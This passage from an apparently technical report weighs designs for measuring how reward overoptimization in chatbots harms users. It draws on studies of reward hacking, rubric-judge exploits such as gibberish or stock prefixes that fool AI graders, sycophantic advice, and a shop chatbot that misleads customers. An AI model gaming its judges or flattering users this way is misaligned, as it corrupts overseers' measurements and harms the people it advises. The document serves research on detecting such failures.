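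When a search's success rate is known, even a search that finds nothing can replace many ordinary tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a campaign that reports harm 90% of the time when a model is unsafe and 10% of the time when it is acceptable. If that campaign finds nothing, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary tests used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The campaign's success rates are hypothetical, and the paper notes that few laboratories report real ones.

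### Dividing 1,000 follow-ups

A developer who doesn't know what kind of problem to expect could divide the budget as follows. The figures assume the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and the trial's detectable difference accounts for three comparisons between arms.

| Part of the study | Follow-ups | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | The current average outcome, to within about 0.14 standard deviations | The overrated responses, since there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none |
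| Top-rated responses | 100 from the top 0.1% and 200 from the next 0.9% | A difference of 0.34 standard deviations between the two groups | Problems below the top 1% |
| Randomized trial | 150 each at n = 1, 64 and 1,000 | A difference of 0.37 standard deviations between two arms | The loss of 0.13 that overrated responses cause at n = 64 |
| Search results | Five for each of ten suspected kinds | Whether a recognizable problem is real | How common it is, and any kind the search never tried |

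In the running example, this study would easily detect the problem. Outcomes in the top 0.1% would average 2.35 standard deviations below those in the next 0.9%, and the trial would show a drop of about 1.08 between n = 64 and n = 1,000. An early check of the results would be especially valuable for protecting the volunteers, because about 95 of the 150 people in the strongest arm would get an overrated response.

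If the overrated responses ranked just below the top 0.5%, about 22 of the 200 follow-ups from the next 0.9% would be of overrated responses. An expert could recognize them, but if they differed from other responses only on average, the group's average would be hard to interpret without a comparison group.

If just 1% of prompts produced harmful outputs, the top-rated sample and the two optimized arms would contain only about six of them in total. Six would probably be enough to reveal the harm if an expert could recognize these outputs, but comparing averages would not reveal it.

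If the random sample of 200 people contains no recognizable failures, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of current responses have one. The sample also measures slight but widespread harm to current users, although it is too small to detect a change much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations from a known earlier average.

The study would need to generate 100,000 responses to find the top-rated ones, and another 450,000 for the trial if every arm draws 1,000 candidates to keep waiting times equal. At one cent each, these roughly 550,000 responses would cost $5,500, compared with $20,000 for the follow-ups.

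A developer who expects experts to recognize the problem could drop the strongest arm and move its 150 follow-ups to the top-rated sample, which would spare volunteers the worst answers. If the likely harm is to well-being, the trial should get more follow-ups. Putting all 1,000 into two equal arms would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 0.18 standard deviations, but the loss at n = 64 is smaller than that.

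## Does what is found before training match what training exploits?

A developer who samples the base model before training, at random or by rating quantile, sees only responses that the model already gives fairly often. Best-of-n has the same limit, since it can only choose among the responses it draws. Supporters of these designs expect a good sample to contain some trace of whatever training later exploits. Supporters of labeling and search doubt this, because training can make a response the model's usual answer even if it was once too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

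### How far training moves a model

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is ln n − (n−1)/n. This is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses, where u is a response's quantile in the original model's score distribution and ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is only 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, and slightly less if several draws are identical.

Training often goes much further than best-of-n sampling can. Wolf and colleagues compared methods of repeated training at 50 to 200 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10²² draws per prompt to reach even 50. In the first round of training, performance collapsed beyond about 200 nats, and the score from the simulated preferences turned negative.

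That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model's output distribution can shift a lot without changing anything that matters. If the model settles on one of two equally good and equally likely wordings at 72 places in a response, that alone adds 50 nats. A developer needs to know how rare the exploited *kind* of response was before training.

Training reinforces only responses that come up during the run, which also limits how rare the kind of response that training exploits can have been beforehand. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 4,000 responses were about 5% of one run, so a whole run drew roughly 80,000. A kind of response that stayed at one in a million would have about an 8% chance of appearing at least once.

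A kind of answer that is very rare before training may become common during it. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers to career questions exaggerate a start-up's prospects, 1% of those support the exaggeration with an invented salary figure, and 1% of those add an invented endorsement from an investor. Only one answer in a million combines all three, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten exaggerations and probably no invented figures or endorsements. But if each step raises the rating, training first makes exaggeration common. Invented figures then appear in about 1% of all answers, so training can reinforce them too, and then the endorsements in the same way.

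The dispute therefore depends partly on whether rare exploits usually have common first steps, which a sample can reveal. A sample will miss a rare exploit that has no such steps, but a short training run probably will too.

### Two curves from 2022

The best-known attempt to connect best-of-n with training is by Gao and colleagues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold model* labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

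Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit well:

gold score under best-of-n = d × (α − β·d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d × (α − β·ln d).

Each method has its own α, which describes the early improvement, and its own β, which describes the later damage. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

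The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. This is good evidence that moderate selection can predict much stronger selection, but not that best-of-n can predict training, because the values of α and β for reinforcement learning came from reinforcement learning runs.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal ratings instead of equal KL divergence. Even then, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score at the same rating, but later reached a higher peak. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to forecast the results of reinforcement learning would have overestimated the gold score after light training and underestimated its peak.

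The gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, even though the larger model started out better and gained less from optimization. This similarity is encouraging for forecasts from small experiments.

These curves are smooth, but a rare defect can produce a curve that isn't. A developer who fitted the best-of-n formula to the running example at n = 4, 16 and 64 would predict a mean outcome of about 1.3 at n = 1,000, but the actual mean is −0.04.

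The gold model also judged responses as a rater would, so the experiment measured how far reward models differ from their raters. It could not show how well raters' approval matches the raters' later outcomes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the rating deliberately.

### Where the curve turns

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the mean outcome can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. They show how to find the turning point from base-model responses that have both a rating and a true score. At the best n, the slope of the mean outcome is zero, so

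∫₀¹ m(u) × (1 + n·ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the running example, the solution is near n = 85.

They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relationship between rating and true score among the top-rated responses. With the top 5% reversed, choosing less aggressively raised the true score by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. This is a strong argument for sampling by quantile if a developer can measure m(u) accurately near the top.

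Their theorem says that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true score. That is too general. Suppose responses in the bottom 90% of ratings have an outcome of 0 and those above have an outcome of 1. The exception is the top 0.1%, where the outcome is 0 again, apart from the top one in a million, where it is 1. The mean outcome under best-of-n is then

0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

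This rises to about 0.95 near n = 45, falls to 0.01 at n = 10,000, and rises again to above 0.99 at n = 10 million. The theorem does hold if m(u) itself turns at most once. So a developer who has found one turning point, or seen outcomes recover after a dip, can't assume there are no more turns beyond the sample.

### Limits on the gain

A more recent scaling law describes how much optimization could help. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the improvement in true quality is at most

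σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the base model raises this ceiling only until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). After that, the data can't support any more improvement.

With 1,000 comparisons from outcome follow-ups, optimizing beyond 7.6 nats would bring no further gains, and that limit would be lower if p is below 1. Ten times as many follow-ups would raise the maximum gain by only about 14% with p = 1. These numbers may be too pessimistic, because the theory treats each response's quality as independent of every other's, whereas a real reward model can learn from one invented salary figure to score others lower.

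The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true quality and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain.

The law held for both best-of-n and exponential reweighting, but the researchers applied both methods to the same 8,192 base-model responses per prompt. Even strong optimization couldn't produce a response outside that pool. The agreement between the methods is therefore little evidence of whether real training finds something new. The researchers left training a model for future work.

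The formula also gives an upper bound on improvement but no lower bound. Two reward models trained on equal amounts of data could have the same upper bound even if only one of them overrates a harmful kind of answer.

### Distance is a poor measure of danger

A model that stays close to the base model is not always safer than one that moves far from it. Wahi (2026) gives a simple example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A base model gives three equally worthless responses with equal probability, and the rating wrongly scores the second one 1 and the others 0. One method changes the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL divergence of 0.280 nats, and lowers the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Another changes them to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but raises the average overrating to 0.40.

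Distance does give a limited guarantee. If rating errors lie within a range of width W, Wahi shows that optimization can change the average error by at most

W × √(KL divergence / 2).

At 2 nats this bound equals W, and the average can never change by more than W. The bound therefore rules out almost nothing at n = 16 (1.8 nats) and nothing at n = 64.

Wahi also worked out a case with five possible responses, two of which were rare, poor and overrated. The base model's mean true score was 0.31. It rose to a peak of 0.68 under best-of-n and 0.67 under reweighting, then declined under both. When the rating instead overrated the most common response, both methods lowered the score from the start. In both cases the score moved in the same direction under the two methods but ended at different values. The comparison used exact formulas and no actual training.

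#### Very rare, very high ratings

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the average rating can increase enormously even when the KL divergence is tiny, if rating errors are *heavy-tailed*. This means that extreme errors are rare, but not rare enough to be negligible.

Suppose the chance of a rating above t is 1/t², so one response in 100 million is rated above 10,000. A model could give such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average rating would rise by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the base model would be only about 0.01 nats. No affordable sample of the base model would contain the responses that caused the increase. The average outcome would barely change, since 99.9% of responses are the same as before, so the main danger here is that training appears to succeed without helping anyone.

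If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving outcomes instead. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail in the ratings that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 chatbot responses. That is reassuring about ordinary responses, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a one-in-a-million error. The researchers also think that errors in practice probably depend on quality.

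They also ran an adversarial search for text that the reward model scored highly. The best text it found was so improbable that a chatbot giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, yet its average rating would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point. Keeping only the chatbot's better-rated responses would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence. Training would therefore gain little by favoring this text, so finding a text through search, as Adv-RM found its unpunctuated text, is not enough to predict that training will produce it.

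### What training on rubrics exploited

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with an AI judge checking each response against a rubric written for that question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models provided a more reliable assessment.

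With the weak judge, the rating rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share grew from 39% to 65% over the run. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A sample taken before training would have given some warning that the weak judge was worse, but it would have understated the gap. On the base model's medical responses, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong judge 4.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. During training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, although the counts before and during training used slightly different definitions of a wrong credit.

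The mix of mistakes also stayed similar throughout training and for both judges. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion, a third to claims the response never made, and a third to text on roughly the right topic. This favors sampling, because a developer who identified these kinds of mistake early would have anticipated most of the later ones.

#### Better by the rubric, worse overall

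A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses to the base model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. This is likely because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded things a response should include, while less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. As training continued, responses grew longer and made more false claims.

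Checking responses against the rubric would not have revealed this, no matter how many responses the developer checked or which ones it chose. Someone would have had to judge them without the rubric. Before training, a developer could have asked experts whether the base model's most complete answers were also its best. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run this test, so it remains unclear whether the decline was already visible among the top-rated base responses or appeared only when training made answers much longer.

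They ran each configuration once, and no patients or doctors took part in the comparison. The result shows that overall quality can fall while a rubric score rises, but it doesn't establish how the longer answers would have affected patients.

#### Repeating the sample during training

If early samples become outdated, a developer can take new ones from the partly trained model. This was part of the reason for the repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues studied. They compared whole distributions of scores to measure how well the reward model matched the simulated preferences, since averages can hide disagreement among the highest-rated responses. The match improved until the model's responses resembled those in the latest training data, then worsened as further training made them less similar. This happened in every round, and most quickly in the first. New samples postpone the problem,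 so a developer planning a long run should plan to sample several times.

### Forecasts of rare behavior

Extrapolation can reach beyond a sample if the same pattern continues there. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers measured the elicitation probability, p, of 100 to 1,000 prompts and converted each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest score among up to 90,000 prompts.

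The forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

This method helps predict what happens when a million people use a chatbot that a few hundred have tested. It assumes the same model and the same mix of prompts, so it can't predict what the model will do after more training. A developer could fit a new line at each checkpoint, but each line would describe only its own checkpoint.

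#### Predicting which exploit, and when

Lyu and colleagues came closer to forecasting training itself by multiplying an exploit's starting rate by the judge's acceptance rate. They used 14 kinds of worthless answer that AI judges sometimes accepted as correct, including gibberish and opening phrases such as "Thought process:". Before training, they fine-tuned the model on examples in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the total, rotating the rates across three runs so that every kind had each rate once. They measured each judge's acceptance rates on 471 problems. A sample of 4,000 responses from the model was enough to find every kind that could win.

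The wording of an exploit mattered a great deal. A judge's acceptance rate for one phrase differed by up to 67 percentage points from its average for similar phrases. A developer therefore needs to test the phrases the model actually writes, and the obvious way to find them is to sample the model. But the researchers had deliberately made the exploits fairly common, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sample could predict an exploit that starts at a frequency of one in a million.

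Predicting *when* an exploit takes over seems to require running some training. Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses use the exploit. They found that the onset depends on the whole training procedure, including the learning rate, the order of the problems and the size of the model. Their forecasts therefore use both the starting model and reference training runs that use less compute.

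EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* reports similarly mixed results for importance sampling. Early in a run, importance sampling gave poor estimates of an exploit's actual probability, but it accurately predicted when a model was on its way to learning the exploit. A developer may be able to rely on a rise in the estimate before the estimate itself is accurate.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, the one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks much more often. This supports the concern that a sample of an earlier model's outputs understates how often a later model will exploit flaws, but it doesn't show whether V3's occasional exploits were the same kinds as R1-Zero's.

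### An experiment to settle it

None of these studies compares all four views on the same training run. The clinical-notes experiment came fairly close, but it tested which labels led to a better repair and involved no forecasts. A direct test would be to record predictions based on each design before training the model, then check which were right.

1. Choose a task with outcomes that are cheap to check, such as factual questions or code. Plant flaws in the rating that reward bad responses with base rates of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. Make some of the rare ones reachable through more common, milder versions, and others not.
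2. Give four separate teams the same base model and rating, and 1,000 outcomes each. One team uses a random sample, one the top rating quantiles, one best-of-n or a short training run, and one adversarial search.
3. Before the main training begins, each team writes down the mean outcome it expects at five later checkpoints. It also lists the kinds of overrated response that it expects to exceed 1% of the model's output, in order of appearance.
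4. Train the model with at least two procedures and three random seeds for each.
5. Follow up 1,000 random responses from every checkpoint and score the forecasts.

Each team's list needs two scores, the share of the exploits that the team predicted and the share of its predictions that came true. With only the first score, the search team could do well by listing everything it found. The forecasts of mean outcomes should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that outcomes will improve in proportion to ratings.

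Relying on sampling would be justified if the quantile team's forecasts stayed accurate through the last checkpoint, including for the rare flaws with milder versions. If those forecasts failed but the ones from the short training run held up, developers should use their follow-ups on checkpoints. Search would be the clear winner only if its team identified exploits that the other teams missed and that later emerged in training.

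The planted flaws would show which designs can work, but applying that result to advice would still require human participants. At $20 per follow-up, the four forecasts would cost $80,000 and the five checkpoints of one training run another $100,000. The human version should probably use fewer checkpoints to limit the cost and the risk to volunteers.

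## Which outcomes can be measured, and on whom?

After picking 1,000 responses, a developer still has to find out how each one affected the person who received it. The developer can ask the person later, have an expert judge the response, or simulate what would have happened next. Asking later comes closest to the real outcome, but it is slow, some people never reply, and testing suspect responses on people may harm them.

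### Asking people weeks later

Recontacting people on a large scale is feasible. In the UK trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues got 2,190 of their 2,302 participants (95%) to complete a second session two to three weeks after the first. They paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the second, to encourage people to return.

The trial shows that follow-up answers can easily mislead without a control group. About 75% of the advice group reported following the chatbot's advice, but so did 60% of the control group, which had only chatted about hobbies. People who reported following the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and this difference was just as large in the control group.

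Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group, relative to where they started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

About 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the control group, had markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. A developer who followed up 1,000 harmless responses would therefore expect about 70 such cases, and could detect this kind of harm only by comparing groups.

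We also can't learn much from the trial about the worst responses, because a safety filter replaced them before anyone saw them. The researchers later estimated that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful and that 22 participants would have received at least one without the filter. Even if all 22 had scored one point lower on well-being, the average would have fallen by only 0.01. A rare defect could therefore have gone unnoticed even then, though the results are good evidence about GPT-4o's ordinary advice.

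Two or three weeks may also be too short. Liang and colleagues, who developed the simulated shop described earlier, define a person's utility as the sum of benefits over time, with later benefits counting less. Suppose each week counts γ times as much as the week before. By their formula, a follow-up that covers the first T weeks can miss up to a fraction

γᵀ

of the largest possible difference between two responses. With γ = 0.98, that is 94% for three weeks and 35% for a year. This is a worst case, since someone who buys the wrong television finds out quickly. For a career change, a year would be much more informative than three weeks, if the developer could still reach people by then.

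### People who don't come back

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Roughly 92% of the people the researchers could still reach took part. A developer that can contact its own users might keep more of them in a follow-up study, but it would still lose anyone who had closed their account.

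Heavy chatbot users and people with higher well-being in the first survey were less likely to answer the second. Average well-being fell from 4.79 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale between the surveys, but part of that fall is probably due to this difference in who responded.

Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. It works best when something affects whether people return but not the outcome. Here, the number of tasks people had already completed on Prolific may have met this condition, since it strongly predicted who returned. The correction can't account for influences that the first survey didn't measure, such as a job loss six months later.

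The size of the problem depends on three numbers. If a share p of people return, outcomes have standard deviation s, and the correlation between returning and having a good outcome is r, the average among those who return is too high by

r × s × √((1 − p)/p).

The table applies this formula with r = 0.1 to the return rates of three studies. For a case where 10% of those who returned reported harm, the last column shows how small or large the true share could be if we assume nothing about the missing people.

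| Study | Share who completed it | Error in the average (standard deviations) | Possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK advice trial | 95% | 0.02 | 9.5% to 14.4% |
| Three-week trial of sycophantic AI | 84% | 0.04 | 8.4% to 24.1% |
| One-year survey of companion users | 37% | 0.13 | 3.7% to 66.6% |

The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error. In the running example, 0.13 standard deviations is also the loss that overrated responses cause under best-of-64. If the people harmed by those responses were slightly less likely to return, a one-year study could miss the loss completely.

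Dropout can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose 37% return in both groups of a trial, but r is −0.05 for people who got optimized responses and 0.05 for people who got ordinary ones. The optimized responses would look 0.13 standard deviations worse even if both groups had done equally well. Equal return rates are therefore only weak evidence that dropout hasn't biased the comparison.

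Comparisons with people who had no chatbot are especially vulnerable to uneven dropout, because the two groups have different amounts to do. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 16% of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one, who only had to fill in two surveys.

Some people never enter a study. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, which left out anyone who quit after a bad experience in the first week. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from the general population and avoided crisis situations for good ethical reasons, so their results may not apply to people in severe distress, whom bad advice could harm most.

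### Asking what people intend to do

Researchers can avoid dropout by asking people about their plans as soon as the conversation ends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past, and it either defended or criticized their behavior.

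In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, but those replies made people less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologizing. Willingness was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports a similar effect from three experiments with 2,405 people.

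This finding is about what people intended to do, so it only suggests that ratings and outcomes differ. Nobody checked whether people went on to apologize or whether their relationships suffered. Intentions do give some indication of behavior, since people in the UK trial who planned to follow the chatbot's advice were more likely to report having done so. In the persuasion research described earlier, however, the AI conversations that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that got the most signatures.

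It is also unclear whether apologizing would have been right. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the second experiment, so some participants may have had little to apologize for.

The choice of comparison probably widened the gap. The researchers told the critical version of GPT-4o to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so some of the gap may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But the gap between top-rated and ordinary responses should be smaller than the gap between flattery and condemnation.

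### Asking an expert

Experts can judge a response the same day, and no participants drop out. Their judgment works well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a clinical note contains invented readings, although a language model did that checking in the experiment described earlier.

Whether advice will help someone is much harder to judge. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used people who give advice professionally to compare AI and human advice. It describes its results as measures of perceived quality and preference, and leaves later behavior and well-being for future work.

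Experts also disagree about how harmful advice is. To build the safety filter for the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues had licensed professionals rate about 6,700 pieces of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across health, careers and relationships.

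Averaging several experts helps. If one expert's judgment has reliability κ, the average of k experts has reliability

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ).

If a developer treats kappa as a reliability, they would need 8 experts per response to reach a reliability of 0.8 in the best case and 33 in the worst. At $20 per review, each response would cost $160 to $660. These estimates may be too high, because basic kappa counts a one-level disagreement as heavily as a four-level one.

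To handle disagreement, the researchers excluded the least consistent raters and discarded responses on which the experts remained far apart. Their filter separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy in a test that left out the middle level of harm. That accuracy applies to fairly clear cases, but overrated advice may often be the kind that experts disagree about, since obviously bad advice is less likely to get top ratings.

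### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulated customer in their shop decides what to buy, learns from a simulation whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and only then rates the chatbot. The method can work even if the simulation makes mistakes. The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so false claims no longer earn a better rating after a bad purchase.

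In the simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Training it on hindsight ratings produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When the small model itself simulated the outcomes, instead of a 70-billion-parameter model, utility was still 0.12.

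#### What the human study checked

Two hundred people then used the trained chatbots in the same kind of shop. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
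| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed a large difference in how well people did. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can hide bad advice. But the researchers had assigned everyone a requirement, the chatbot's replies were prewritten, and the study took about five minutes. The outcome was a fact about a product, so the study didn't test whether a simulation can predict how someone's life will turn out.

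A separate check compared the simulated customer with real people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose the better of two chatbots, and the simulated customer's choice matched the majority's every time. That result is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. The simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

People judging an outcome in hindsight can also miss what they never learned. In one published example of this failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer got what they had asked for and had no reason to complain, but the utility was only 0.81. A real follow-up has the same weakness, since people can't report, for example, the better job they would have found with better advice.

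#### Simulated people who stay interested

Real people can lose interest and walk away. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simulated people do the same, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

The main comparison used 374 conversations. At several points in each one, a language model wrote what the customer might say next. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones.

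Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested cut the overall bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers remained nearly as large. The simulator's replies showed less interest in general, even when it was imitating people who went on to buy. An error that depends on the eventual outcome is especially bad for a follow-up study, because subtracting the same amount from every simulated result can't remove it. Chen measured this at one company and looked at the next message instead of the final decision, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

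Other comparisons also found that simulated people are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulators were more cooperative and gave more positive feedback. But simulated users can make an AI system look worse as well as better. On the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with real ones.

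Simulation made it practical for Liang and colleagues to collect 11,000 comparisons for each task, and it puts nobody at risk. For career advice, a developer could use it to decide which responses deserve a real follow-up. They should also follow up some responses that looked harmless in the simulation, especially top-rated ones, to see how often the simulation is wrong.

### When a study could harm people

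A design that is good at finding harmful responses gives each participant a high chance of receiving one. The next table uses the sample sizes calculated earlier for the running example. The third column applies if an expert can recognize an overrated response. The last column applies if the harm shows only in group averages and equals one standard deviation per overrated response.

| Design | Chance that a participant's response is overrated | Overrated responses in a study that is 95% likely to find one | Overrated responses per arm in a trial of average harm |
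|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.1% | 3 | 15,700 |
| Top 1% of ratings | 10% | 3 | 157 |
| Best-of-64 | 6.2% | 3 | 250 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 2 | 25 |

A trial with strong optimization requires the fewest people in total to receive a bad response. But each participant in the best-of-1,000 arm would face a 63% risk of receiving one, and the developer would have created that risk. A trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows which group will do better, so it becomes harder to ask anyone to join an arm as the developer grows more confident that it contains harmful advice.

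Consent and monitoring can make moderate risks acceptable. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively minor conflicts and explained afterward that the researchers had decided in advance whose side the AI would take. These protections can interfere with the measurement. A warning may make people less likely to act on bad advice. Explaining the deception immediately may change what they do next, but waiting two months would leave them misled for that long.

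A filter causes a similar problem by removing the responses the developer wants to study, but the developer can count what it removes. If it blocks more responses at n = 64 than at n = 1, that suggests optimization is producing more harmful advice, and the developer can learn this without showing anyone the blocked responses. Trials at moderate n and sampling by rating quantile are still workable with consent and a filter, but giving people the worst results of an adversarial search is not.

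**Stopping rules** protect people only if outcomes arrive while others are still waiting to join. In the UK trial, all the first sessions took place between July 3 and July 10, 2025, and follow-ups began on July 17, so even a disastrous result would have come too late to spare anyone the conversation. A developer could instead divide a 150-person arm into five groups of 30 and wait two months after each. In the running example, the first group would probably reveal the harm at n = 1,000, which would spare the other 120 people. If no harm appeared, the trial would take ten months. Staggering the groups makes a graded trial more defensible, especially if it starts with weak optimization, but about 19 people in the first group would still get an overrated response.

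**Using only expert review** removes the risk to users. The developer can still use labeling, adversarial search and sampling by rating quantile, and experts can examine best-of-n responses at any n. But the developer can't run randomized trials, so it gets no direct evidence about effects that build up over weeks, such as loneliness, dependence or the attachment that appeared in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots.

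**Low-stakes tasks with known answers** allow every design, including best-of-1,000 and responses found by search. In the simulated shop, people who chose the wrong product found out within minutes and lost no money. But people may behave differently when their own job is at stake. In the UK trial, people reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, which is some evidence that they don't become much more careful, though the trial didn't assign the stakes at random. Tasks with known answers also can't show how advice affects well-being.

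**Following up only responses that users have already received** exposes nobody to new responses. It suits random sampling and sampling by rating quantile. It can't test an unreleased model, and it can confirm a search result only if a user has received a similar response.

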